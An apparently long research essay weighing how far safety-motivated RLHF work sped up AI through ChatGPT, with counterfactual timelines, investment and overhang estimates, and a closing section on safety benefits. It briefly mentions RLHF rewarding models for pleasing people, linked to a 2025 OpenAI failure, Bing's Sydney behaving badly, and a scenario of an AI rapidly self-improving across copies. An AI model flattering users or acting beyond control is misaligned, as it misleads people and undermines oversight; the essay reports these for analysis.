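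The formula assumes that the benefits and harms built up over the same years, but Christiano's defence is stronger if they did not. OpenAI's team published its first RLHF results with language models in September 2019. If others would have reached that point in early 2022, the head start gave safety researchers nearly two and a half years to study the method, but ChatGPT might have come out on the same day without it. If others would have needed until late 2023, the head start gave researchers more than four years, but ChatGPT might have come out up to a year later without it. The first few years of the head start had little commercial effect because nobody was yet selling a popular chatbot.

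But Christiano also concedes that the head start may have helped less than he hoped. Most of the follow-up methods did not work well with GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models. Researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that worked with smaller models. He called this the most compelling argument he knew that the work did not have much impact.

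His original reason for the project was that most machine learning researchers thought human feedback was too expensive, which is also in tension with the claim that others would soon have done it. His work was hard to replace if they would have kept thinking so, but persuading them made less difference if they would soon have changed their minds anyway. The second seems more likely, because training budgets were growing much faster than the cost of hiring raters, so human feedback looked cheaper by comparison every year.

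### How long the delay might have been

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* also warns that even a small early advance can grow into a large one. A reply to the post suggested a simpler test: ask how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same advance. If capability C grows exponentially at rate k from a starting level C₀, and a discovery suddenly multiplies it by 1 + a, then

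C₀(1 + a) · e^(kt) = C₀ · e^(k(t + s)), where s = ln(1 + a)/k

Here t is the time since the discovery and s is how far ahead of schedule it puts the field. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that raises capability by 10% puts the field about seven weeks ahead, and the field is still seven weeks ahead ten years later, even though the gap in capability has grown.

The same is true whenever the speed of progress depends only on current capability. The lead can grow if the discovery attracts new investment, or change if progress depends on something with its own timetable, such as building chip factories. The time others would have needed is still the natural first estimate of the lead.

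OpenAI expanded its language team in 2018, and about two years later the team had produced summaries that seemed ready for production. Anthropic, whose founders already knew the method, published its RLHF assistant in April 2022, a little over a year after they left OpenAI. Meta, which had OpenAI's papers as a guide, released Llama 2 less than eight months after ChatGPT. A capable team with only the academic work on games and translation to build on would probably have needed one to two years.

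The starting date matters even more. If Schulman's group had begun in late 2020, soon after GPT-3, it could have had RLHF working by late 2022, without delaying ChatGPT. If nobody had begun until OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, an RLHF chatbot would have arrived between March 2024 and March 2025, 16 to 28 months after ChatGPT's actual release.

The estimates below are rough judgements of how much later than November 2022 each kind of chatbot would have appeared, assuming the same base models.

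| Work removed | Chatbot trained with RLHF | Chatbot about as good as ChatGPT, by any method |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF | 0–6 months | 0–3 months |
| OpenAI's work on RLHF after 2020 | 3–9 months | 0–6 months |
| All safety-motivated work on RLHF | 0–28 months | 0–12 months, most likely 3–6 |

Christiano's absence alone would probably have made little difference, because Geoffrey Irving was even more convinced that the team should work on language. Even without OpenAI's work after 2020, its staff could have started from the published summarization method, much as Meta later started from OpenAI's papers.

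If nobody motivated by safety had worked on RLHF, OpenAI would have had to choose its contractors, write their instructions and collect suitable examples without the alignment team's experience. Several rounds of editing could have added a few months, and worries about rare bad answers might have added more. The delay would have exceeded a year only if OpenAI had failed to find any good way to make GPT-3.5, and then GPT-4, follow instructions, even while paying customers complained that they didn't.

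## Why did ChatGPT take off when earlier models had not?

ChatGPT took off because it gave the public free and easy access to an assistant that was good at many tasks and reliable enough to stay online. Earlier products had some of these qualities but not all. RLHF improved the assistant, but it can't explain ChatGPT's success by itself, since the public had ignored other models that OpenAI trained on human feedback. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, GPT-4 or a Microsoft chatbot would probably have had a similar effect within months.

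### The first ten weeks

In the first 24 hours, people asked ChatGPT to debug code, write a *Seinfeld* script, suggest a cookie recipe and do their homework. According to Kahn, it passed a million users within five days, while Facebook took ten months to reach that number.

The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users in December 2022 and 100 million monthly users in January 2023. According to ITIF's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok’s or Instagram’s* (2023), TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram took two and a half years.

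UBS based these numbers on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). They did not come from OpenAI. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, puts the underlying estimate at 123 million unique visitors. A person with a phone and a laptop can be counted twice in such an estimate, which also includes people who looked at the page and left. Wodecki also cites a Similarweb figure of 266 million "total users" since launch. That is more than the December and January estimates combined, so people can't have been counted the same way in all three figures.

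*Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) provides an independent check, using a company's records of what 11,752 people did online. By the end of May 2023, 1,386 of them, or 12%, had used ChatGPT, and all but 42 of those users had used it more than once. The company paid these people to let it track them, so they may not be typical. Gergely Orosz reports in *Inside OpenAI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023. The UBS estimate for January may have been too high, but even half of it would have been 50 million people within two months of ChatGPT's release.

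The early users were unrepresentative of the public. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found from OpenAI's records that about 80% of active users in the first few months had typically masculine first names. Similarweb listed software and electronics among visitors' main interests and estimated that 64% of desktop visits in January came from people going straight to the site, which suggests that ChatGPT spread much more by word of mouth and news coverage than by advertising.

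### How Microsoft and Google reacted

Microsoft invested up to $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, on top of about $3 billion it had already put in. Other investors competed for shares at a reported valuation of $29 billion. Documents obtained by *Fortune* included projections for 2022 of less than $30 million in revenue and a loss of about $545 million. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to help raise its revenue to $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024.

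ChatGPT was only part of the reason for Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. The two companies were already partners, and OpenAI was already raising money when it launched the chatbot. But ChatGPT gave Microsoft a new reason to hurry, because its search engine, Bing, had about 3% of the market and Google had more than 90%. By early February 2023, Microsoft was building OpenAI's technology into Bing and its Office software, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023).

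Google had more to lose, since search brought in about 60% of its revenue. In December 2022, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved teams from other work to AI products (9to5Google, *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*). At the start of February, he promised investors that Google would release its latest AI technology "very soon". On 6 February, the company announced a rival chatbot called Bard (Bove (2023), *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*).

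Bard ran on LaMDA, a chatbot Google had announced 21 months earlier. Google therefore didn't need a research breakthrough to respond to ChatGPT, and it already knew how good language models had become. Its executives had repeatedly declined to release a chatbot, and they changed their minds when a competitor's became popular enough to threaten search. A better model that only developers used would have been much less likely to provoke this reaction, since GPT-3 had been available to developers since 2020 and hadn't provoked it.

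### Why the launch surprised OpenAI

John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about it before the launch, because they had already trained GPT-4. His group had let 30 or 40 friends and relatives try the chatbot, and they "basically liked it" but didn't rave about it. Altman said in January that he would have expected about a tenth of the hype.

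Willison (2025) quotes an oral history from *MIT Technology Review* in which Jan Leike calls the response to ChatGPT overwhelming. In the same piece, Schulman says he had expected the chatbot to feel intuitive to people and gain a following, but not such a large one.

The surprise among OpenAI's staff is weak evidence that ChatGPT was no great technical advance, because they had watched the models improve gradually and were comparing this one with GPT-4. They were poorly placed to judge how it would look to someone who had last seen a chatbot on a bank's website. Their surprise fits Paul Christiano's view that language models had become far better than most people realized.

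The small trial was also a poor test of a product that people learn to use from one another. The early testers hadn't known what to talk to the chatbot about. After the launch, social media filled with examples, and Schulman thinks people got ideas from them. This couldn't have happened to the same extent in a trial of 40 people.

### Comparing the explanations

In his argument with Oliver Habryka, Christiano credited ChatGPT's conversational training and easy access more than RLHF. He thought these two differences let news of how good language models had become go viral, and that any large difference in capability probably came mostly from other improvements.

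Luck in timing is another possibility. So is RLHF itself, if it made the assistant more pleasant and kept it from embarrassing OpenAI. Several other products had some of these advantages:

| Product | Free public page? | Trained for open conversation? | Trained with RLHF? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI, 2022) | No, sold to developers | No | No, but supervised training used human ratings | Little public attention |
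| BlenderBot 3 (Meta, August 2022) | Yes, for US adults | Yes | No, but supervised training used human corrections | Bad publicity, no boom |
| Character.AI (September 2022) | Yes | Yes | Not published | Attracted users, no boom |
| Galactica (Meta, November 2022) | Yes | No | No | Closed after three days |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, November 2022) | No, sold to developers | No | Yes | Little public attention |
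| ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Boom |

Schulman mainly attributed ChatGPT's popularity to ease of use. He told Manke that people had already encountered models of similar quality, but those had been harder to use. One commenter in the Christiano–Habryka discussion went further: he thought a typical journalist or investor would have been just as excited if OpenAI had made the chatbot with imitation and clever prompts, provided it was as convenient and free.

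People could have had much the same help from OpenAI's developer models months earlier, which supports the idea that ChatGPT took off because it had a free chat page. But a free chat page was not enough by itself. BlenderBot 3 had one, but its model was weaker. Character.AI also had one, but the company presented it mainly as a way to talk to fictional characters.

Two other commenters thought the conversation itself had improved. One had asked text-davinci-002 to write dialogues several times and been unimpressed, but he tried ChatGPT on its release day and quickly found it much better. The other had spent the previous month experimenting with GPT-3 and found both interfaces about equally convenient, but was struck by how well ChatGPT kept track of a long conversation. Both already knew how to use the developer tools, so they were well placed to judge the change in quality, but their reactions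 are weak evidence of what attracted newcomers. Their experience also can't show whether the improvement came from RLHF, the conversational training data or other changes to the model.

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, said the company shipped the chat interface in ten days because it was the simplest option, according to Lenny Distilled, a collection of quotations from Lenny Rachitsky's podcast. He is "baffled by how much it took off". The page for the full interview includes the lack of a waitlist among the accidental decisions that turned out to matter.

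Offering the page free to everyone was harder. Altman put the computing cost at a few cents per chat. If each of the 13 million daily visitors in UBS's January estimate had one two-cent chat a day, the cost would be about $8 million a month. OpenAI could afford this with Microsoft's support. A start-up using OpenAI's models would have had to pay for every answer, which may be one reason nobody else had built a free chat page on them.

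*Training for conversation.* According to Patel's interview with Schulman, putting a chat page in front of text-davinci-003 would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. That model wrote well, including poetry, but was less accurate than ChatGPT about facts and its own limits. In November 2022, OpenAI had two models trained with RLHF, and only the one trained for conversation and given a public page took off. This comparison is limited because text-davinci-003 came out shortly before ChatGPT and had little time to find an audience.

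RLHF may also be part of the reason OpenAI chose a chat format. According to Kahn, a team at OpenAI wanted to use reinforcement learning to make its models do what users asked, and chose a chatbot partly because conversation would provide constant human feedback. Schulman says the idea came from his earlier work on answering questions by searching the web. If Kahn is right, RLHF research was partly responsible for the training for conversation that Christiano credited when he compared the two.

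One reason was that ChatGPT behaved better. Bad answers had quickly damaged the public demonstrations of BlenderBot 3 and Galactica. ChatGPT also made things up, and Altman called such systems "impressive but not robust". But it usually refused the most obviously harmful requests, and OpenAI never had to close it as Meta had closed Galactica. Schulman told Manke that ChatGPT was perhaps "slightly above threshold" in making fewer things up and being more accurate about its own limits.

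A small improvement can determine whether a chatbot spreads or fades when each user persuades about one other person to try it. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot and each persuades an average of 0.95 others, who do the same in turn. After 50 rounds, only about 77 new people are joining per round. If people are about 10% more willing to recommend it, so that each persuades 1.05 others, about 11,500 are joining.

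A slightly worse version of ChatGPT would probably have spread more slowly but still become very popular. UBS's estimate of ChatGPT's monthly visitors more than doubled between December and January, even though heavy traffic often overloaded its servers. RLHF would have been decisive only if, without it, OpenAI couldn't have released the chatbot or would have withdrawn it after serious public failures.

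Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had made people curious about AI earlier in 2022. According to an account that Willison quotes, their success was one reason OpenAI returned to the chatbot after shelving it. ChatGPT probably benefited from this interest, but so did Galactica, which Meta released only two weeks earlier without the same success.

No single factor explains all six cases. Only ChatGPT combined a strong general-purpose model, training for conversation and free public access. It was also the only public chatbot of the six known to have used RLHF, so the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of that combination. It does rule out the claim that RLHF accounted for nearly all of the difference, because OpenAI's other RLHF model did not take off.

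### Would GPT-4 have set off the boom anyway?

If Christiano is right that people would have noticed the progress by the time GPT-4 came out, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by months rather than years. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT, and released GPT-4 three and a half months later, in March 2023.

A stronger model would not necessarily have attracted the public by itself. OpenAI had released GPT-3 and its successors to developers, and most people took no notice. If it had done the same with GPT-4, the boom would not have started until somebody built a popular product on it. By the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023, millions of people were already using ChatGPT and reporters were following every release, so the excitement that month doesn't show how the public would have reacted without ChatGPT.

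Even without ChatGPT, the chatbot boom seems much more likely to have begun by the end of 2023 than in 2025, because several companies were already close to a public chatbot. Users in India were encountering Microsoft's Sydney chatbot before ChatGPT's release, and Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to put an OpenAI model into Bing. It might have moved more slowly without ChatGPT's success, but it already had the idea. Anthropic also had an unreleased assistant.

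But OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF too, so GPT-4 can't count as a trigger independent of RLHF. Even after that training, the first versions were too erratic to release. Without RLHF, OpenAI would have needed another way to make GPT-4 reliable, and might have released it later or with tighter restrictions.

If OpenAI had cancelled ChatGPT but kept RLHF, GPT-4 or Bing would probably have started the chatbot boom in the spring or summer of 2023. If nobody had developed RLHF, both ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have been harder to finish, though GPT-4's stronger base model could have made up for some of the difference. Bing's chatbot, Sydney, attracted enormous attention by behaving badly, and Microsoft didn't withdraw it, so a powerful chatbot that was hard to control might have been enough to alert Google and investors. Without RLHF, the boom would most likely have begun a few months later than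 it did, and perhaps as much as a year later if companies had been more cautious about releasing models they couldn't control as well.

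## By how much did the boom speed up AI, and what share belongs to RLHF research?

RLHF research probably brought powerful AI forward by a few days to a few weeks, counting only its effect through the chatbot boom. Nobody has measured this, and the published figures are guesses. The biggest unknown is how much the boom sped up AI progress. RLHF may also have helped researchers develop later training methods, and that effect could be larger.

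### The published guesses

Most of these estimates concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

| Who made the guess | Cause | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | How much sooner AGI arrives |
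| Oliver Habryka | ChatGPT | About $10 billion | Extra investment in AI |
| Oliver Habryka | ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | How much sooner AGI arrives |
| Oliver Habryka | RLHF's part in ChatGPT | At least half of ChatGPT's effect, so at least 4–8 weeks | How much sooner AGI arrives |
| An online critic of Anthropic | Anthropic's existence | 3–5 months | How much sooner transformative AI arrives |
| Remmelt Ellen | OpenAI's existence | At least a few years | How much sooner a product like ChatGPT arrives |

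All of these people said they were guessing, and they were guessing about different things, so Ellen and Christiano could both be right. Ellen asks when somebody would have built a similar chatbot if OpenAI, and therefore GPT-2 and GPT-3, had never existed. Christiano asks when far more capable systems would arrive without one particular researcher.

Christiano guessed that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during his years at OpenAI. Three-tenths of a percent of four years is about four days. He thought this put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in that period, but not among the top ten. His estimate covers his work on training language models as well as RLHF, so RLHF alone would account for less.

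The critic of Anthropic thought competition from the company had led OpenAI to release both ChatGPT and GPT-4 early. A defender of AI companies that try to be careful replied that releasing a product a few months early doesn't bring AGI forward by the same amount. The defender argued that the leading developers already had enough money to work at nearly full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that GPT-4 would have been just as impressive, and could have earned as much, if the public had never seen ChatGPT.

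How much this reply reduces the estimate depends on what was limiting investment. If investors needed time to react after first seeing a good chatbot, an earlier chatbot led them to invest earlier. If they were responding to how good the models were, ChatGPT's release date mattered little as long as GPT-4 came out on schedule. The person who replied expected the truth to lie somewhere in between.

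### How $10 billion becomes a few weeks

Habryka and Christiano made their estimates in early 2023, in the same discussion where they argued about ChatGPT's quality. Habryka thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He considered this equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

Christiano called this "totally unreasonable". He listed other things that had affected investment, including OpenAI's existence, the surprising success of transformers and Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively. He argued that if each deserved credit on the scale Habryka was using, together they would explain far more variation in investment than there had been.

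Much of the disagreement was about what counts as AI investment. Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total varied by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. By these estimates, product success accounted for $50–125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion was between 8% and 20% of that.

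Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once he understood how broad the total was, because it meant an increase of only 2–5%. He also pointed out a mistake in the original argument that had made Habryka's figure look worse than it was. The variances of independent causes add, so if AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion (√100 × 10 = 100).

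Christiano then guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He didn't show his working, but another of his rules of thumb gives about the same result. He has suggested that 10% more people working on AI capabilities would speed up progress by about 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and progress also depends on computing power. If money works similarly, 2–5% more of it speeds up progress by 0.6–1.5%. The gain over one year is then

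0.006 × 52 ≈ 0.3 weeks to 0.015 × 52 ≈ 0.8 weeks

and over two and a half years it is about 0.8 to 2 weeks. Christiano's final estimate for the release of ChatGPT, one to four weeks, was a little higher because he thought it had also sped up AI in other ways.

Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted was more harmful than average, because much of it would go directly towards building AGI. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AGI research speeds up AGI ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. For the mix of spending that ChatGPT attracted, he multiplied the effect by three to five. Multiplying Christiano's figure of one to two weeks by this factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka reached 8–16 weeks by also allowing for a small chance that ChatGPT had dramatically changed the race between companies.

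The multiplier is hard to check. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the most advanced models. This suggests that much of the investment since 2022 has advanced those models less than you'd expect from its size. But it doesn't contradict Habryka, who claimed only that a good part of the extra money would go towards AGI.

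His estimate of total investment was probably too high. Another participant in the discussion calculated that if four large companies each spent $50 billion on AI in 2023, with average salaries of $300,000 and two dollars of equipment for every dollar of pay, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total staff of 100,000 to 200,000. The participant thought $50 billion for all of them together was more likely.

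Later data supports this doubt. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* covers capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers, at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined capex grew 70% a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, reaching nearly $500 billion in 2025. That rate implies they spent roughly $160–170 billion in 2023 for all purposes, although this leaves out salaries and other companies.

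If the world invested only $100 billion in AI in 2023, the $10 billion attributed to ChatGPT would have raised the total by 10%. Christiano's calculation would then give a speedup of about four weeks instead of one to two.

### A worked example

These estimates combine the size of the boom with how long it would otherwise have taken to arrive. It's easier to see what matters if the two are separate. A simple model is

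acceleration = g × D × s

Here g is how much the boom raised the pace of AI progress, D is how many months later a substitute for ChatGPT would have started the boom, and s is the share of the boom that RLHF explains. Suppose the boom raised the pace by 20%, a substitute would have come six months later, and RLHF explains 30% of it. The acceleration is then

0.2 × 6 × 0.3 = 0.36 months

or about 11 days.

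Six months is a reasonable delay to assume, since GPT-4 and Microsoft's chatbot were both close to release. One commenter in a related discussion independently guessed that Google and other companies were about six months from releasing a similar product. The 30% allows for the contributions of the base model, the chat format and the free public page. The 20% is only a convenient round number.

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

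| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the pace of progress (g) | 5% | 3 days | 50% | 27 days |
| Delay before a substitute (D) | 3 months | 5 days | 12 months | 22 days |
| RLHF's share of the boom (s) | 10% | 4 days | 60% | 22 days |

With all three low values, the acceleration is about half a day. With all three high values, it is 3.6 months.

Doubling any one of the inputs doubles the answer, so the increase in the pace of progress matters most because it is the least certain. Several companies had chatbots or better models nearly ready, which limits how long the delay could have been. Comparisons between models trained with and without RLHF put looser limits on RLHF's share. There is no comparable evidence of how fast AI would have advanced without the boom.

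The formula slightly exaggerates the effect. The 0.36 months is an amount of progress at the old pace, and developers working 20% faster would cover the same ground in less time. The corrected formula is

acceleration = s × g × D / (1 + g)

which gives 0.3 months, or nine days. In this version, the acceleration can never be longer than the delay, however large the boom. If ChatGPT made everything that followed happen six months sooner, it brought AGI forward by six months at most.

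The critic of Anthropic disagreed, arguing that the effects of early releases compound because they attract talent and investment, and AI then helps speed up AI research. On this view, releasing a product three months early could bring AGI forward by more than three months. The reply was that later products would have attracted the same talent and money, as long as enough time remained before AGI for these to have an effect. That seems right for ChatGPT, unless a few months' lead changed something permanently, such as which companies survived.

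We can also estimate the speedup without the 30%, using how much later the boom would have started without any safety-motivated work on RLHF. A chatbot as good as ChatGPT would most likely have appeared three to six months later. If the boom had waited for it, the corrected formula with a 20% increase gives a speedup of 15 to 30 days. This is probably too high, because a somewhat worse chatbot, or GPT-4, could have started the boom earlier.

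### Investment and progress since 2022

Capital spending at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from $251 billion in 2024 to over $416 billion in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. That one-year increase was more than 16 times the $10 billion in extra investment that Habryka attributed to ChatGPT.

Spending kept rising in 2026. Epoch AI calculated that the five companies would spend $770 billion that year if the trend continued, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that growth was still on track with Epoch AI's earlier projection. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware (2026) put the planned spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion. The five companies' share of all capital spending by S&P 500 firms rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026), and analysts expect it to reach 52%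 by 2028.

These figures don't show what ChatGPT caused, for several reasons:

- They include spending that has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's total covers trucks, warehouses and satellites, for example.
- Large companies had unusual amounts of money to spend. Firms in the S&P 500 held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital in 2021, three times the level at the peak of the dot-com boom.
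- Later products also attracted investment. A company that ordered chips in 2025 was responding to the models and revenues of 2025 as well as to ChatGPT.

The last reason is the most serious. ChatGPT may have set off all this spending, but GPT-4 could have done much the same a few months later. In that case most of the money would still have arrived, and ChatGPT's effect would be to make it arrive sooner. Christiano made this point in 2023, when he said it would be better to ask how many dollars were moved forward in time, and by how much.

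AI capabilities have also advanced faster since the boom began. METR, which tests AI systems, tracks the longest tasks that the best models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later lowered its results for recent models by up to 20%.

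Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

Neither organisation can observe how AI would have progressed without ChatGPT, and the timing does not clearly show that ChatGPT caused the faster progress. The change Epoch found came 17 months after ChatGPT's release. New data centres and research teams take time to produce better models, so a delay would be natural. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in the autumn of 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers train them with a lot of reinforcement learning. The new technique could explain much of the faster progress, though the boom may have funded its development.

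METR's figures can still provide a generous estimate for the model. A doubling time of 89 days instead of 196 means that progress became about 2.2 times as fast, so g would be 1.2 if the boom caused the entire change. With a six-month delay and a 30% share for RLHF, the corrected formula gives

0.3 × 1.2 × 6 / 2.2 ≈ 1 month

So even if the boom more than doubled the pace of progress, RLHF would have sped up AI by about a month through ChatGPT, unless the delay was much longer than six months or RLHF's share was much higher than 30%.

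More recent data also suggests that extra money buys less progress than one might expect. Epoch's index has risen by a roughly steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while spending on data centres has grown by about 70% a year. The comparison is rough, because Epoch could have built the index on a different scale, but it fits Christiano's assumption that a given percentage increase in resources produces a much smaller increase in speed.

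### Would later progress have made up for a delay?

The boom sped up AI by less overall if a slower start would have led to faster growth afterwards. Christiano thinks this would have happened without RLHF, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and then changed their minds more abruptly. Companies that had spent little on AI could also have increased their spending faster once they noticed. Christiano would prefer that the first transformative AI systems cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because developers who already spend heavily have less room to increase their spending suddenly.

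This is the overhang argument, that delay lets unused potential build up. Christiano thought such effects cancelled most of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF. If they cancelled 70% of it, the 11 days in the worked example would shrink to about three.

He thinks people at OpenAI were wrong overall when they used the argument to justify scaling up language models, probably in part because they wanted to believe it. He thinks the overhang was real, but that faster progress had larger downsides, such as giving the safety community less time to grow.

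Other technologies offer little evidence that progress catches up after a delay. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports that a search through several hundred graphs found no good example of a technology returning quickly to its earlier trend after an outside event stopped progress. Land speed records came closest. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. The record rose little until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke it, and then rose very quickly for two years without quite reaching the old trend.

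AI Impacts offers three explanations for the lack of examples:

1. Governments rarely lift a ban completely.
2. Investors and talented people move to other fields during a ban.
3. Producers of the technology's main inputs, such as chips, lose customers and develop those inputs more slowly.

These explanations apply better to a long government ban than to the absence of ChatGPT. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, other companies would still have been free to release something similar, and researchers would have had little reason to leave the field. Chip makers would have had fewer orders for a while, but they also sold chips for video games and other computing. Progress is therefore more likely to catch up after a delay of a few months than after the bans AI Impacts had in mind.

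A post called *Against “argument from overhang risk”* makes a broader case against the idea that AI progress would catch up after a pause in training large models. It argues that a pause would also reduce investment in chip production, research and developer tools, and would discourage people from entering the field. Many of these inputs depend on one another, so developers would have to rebuild them in sequence after the pause. The post cites a then-recent shortage of AI chips as evidence that manufacturers expand cautiously even when demand is booming.

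One reader replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. The computing power a dollar buys would grow 64-fold, and better algorithms would multiply the effect by at least another 64. Companies would also become willing to spend eight times as much on a single training run, so the largest run could jump by a factor of about 32,000:

64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768

The calculation depends on research and spending plans growing at full speed while nobody trains a large model, which is the assumption disputed in the post. At the same rates, a six-month pause would produce a jump of less than sixfold. Without ChatGPT, training would not have paused, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4. The unused potential would have been mainly the gap between what models could do and what the public knew, and GPT-4's release could have closed much of that gap within a day.

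Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument for another reason. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that steady spending doesn't guarantee steady change. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs, which would soon allow thousands of faster and smarter systems to run. Developers could also run many copies of a finished model on the computing power used to train it.

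They add that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then set out to build far more computing hardware. This is evidence about Altman's motives and doesn't make the argument false, but the wider record does weaken it. ChatGPT would have reduced the overhang if it had simply led companies to use existing chips. Instead, companies responded to the boom by building data centres much faster, as Ellen's objection to early scaling would predict.

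Some evidence also supports Christiano. Epoch AI reports that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up construction further would require dramatic economic changes. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending indefinitely, so their early spending has left less room for rapid growth later. Some of ChatGPT's head start has probably disappeared for this reason, but there is no good basis for saying how much.

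### More companies in the race

Apart from the weeks themselves, Habryka worried most that ChatGPT brought in more competitors. He thought governments would find AI much harder to regulate once Microsoft and Google were both committed to it. He also expected both companies to be less careful than the smaller, more independent labs that had led the field until then.

A model that counts only how many days sooner AGI arrives leaves out the effect of new developers entering the field. If ChatGPT brought AGI forward by two weeks but permanently added several reckless developers, those developers could matter more than the two weeks. They would also make it harder for any one company to slow down.

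Competition has become close since then. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. But Microsoft and Google had strong reasons to enter the race even without ChatGPT, and Microsoft was testing a chatbot before OpenAI's launch. ChatGPT probably affected when they committed themselves more than whether they did.

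Others in these discussions thought the rush might help regulation. Large companies sometimes support rules that are costly for smaller rivals, and a sudden series of breakthroughs could alarm the public. The commenter who thought other companies were about six months behind OpenAI similarly argued that if companies had released chatbots more gradually, people might have got used to each one without noticing how fast AI was changing. An earlier boom also meant that politicians started paying attention earlier, which partly makes up for the lost time if they also act earlier.

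### From human feedback to reasoning models

RLHF may also have sped up AI by contributing to later training methods. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason and to carry out multi-step tasks as agents. Lambert sees this training as building on RLHF, though its rewards come from checking answers rather than human preferences.

RLHF gave developers practice at running reinforcement learning on very large language models without destabilizing them. They also learned to start with some supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which can be needed before reinforcement learning on checkable problems too. Some early assistants, such as WebGPT, already had features of agents.

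But PPO also works with rewards that don't come from human feedback, and translation researchers had used automatic scores as rewards before anyone applied RLHF to GPT-2. The reinforcement learning specialists at OpenAI and DeepMind would almost certainly have tried automatic rewards on problems with checkable answers once their models were good enough.

Christiano's own description of RLHF suggests that it was an obvious step. When a critic cited RLHF as an example of a safety researcher's idea helping capabilities, Christiano replied that it was a typical case of "just stack layers and optimize the thing you care about". He thought safety researchers' original ideas had done little to speed up AI compared with their work on scaling. He wrote this before reasoning models appeared, so he wasn't judging how RLHF contributed to them.

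Even a small contribution here could outweigh the effect through ChatGPT. Suppose reasoning models caused the whole 90% increase in speed that Epoch measured, and experience with RLHF brought them forward by one month. The corrected formula, with RLHF responsible for all of that month, gives

0.9 × 1 / 1.9 ≈ 0.47 months

or about two weeks, compared with nine days for the effect through ChatGPT. No published estimate says whether the real figure is a month, a day or a year. It would depend on how long reinforcement learning specialists would have needed to learn the same practical lessons from checkable problems alone.

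## What did the research do for safety?

RLHF made language models somewhat more truthful and much better at following instructions, and it gave safety researchers a working method to study and build on. It also rewards models for pleasing people, which contributed to a public failure at OpenAI in 2025. Companies would probably have made most of the product improvements without the safety researchers. By starting early, the researchers mainly gained time to learn how the method fails, and OpenAI did not always act on what they learned.

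### Solving the basic problems first

Christiano mainly defends the work by arguing that people can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until somebody has implemented solutions to the basic ones. Before RLHF worked, anyone who wanted to study its deeper flaws had to describe hypothetical faults in a system that didn't exist yet, and few people in machine learning found that convincing. Researchers can also use a working system to test which of the predicted failures are real. Christiano thinks it is very uncertain which ones are, and that safety researchers take weak arguments about the question too seriously.

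He also thinks much of the earlier alignment work dealt with problems that human feedback can solve. That work would have been necessary only if human feedback had turned out to be far too expensive.

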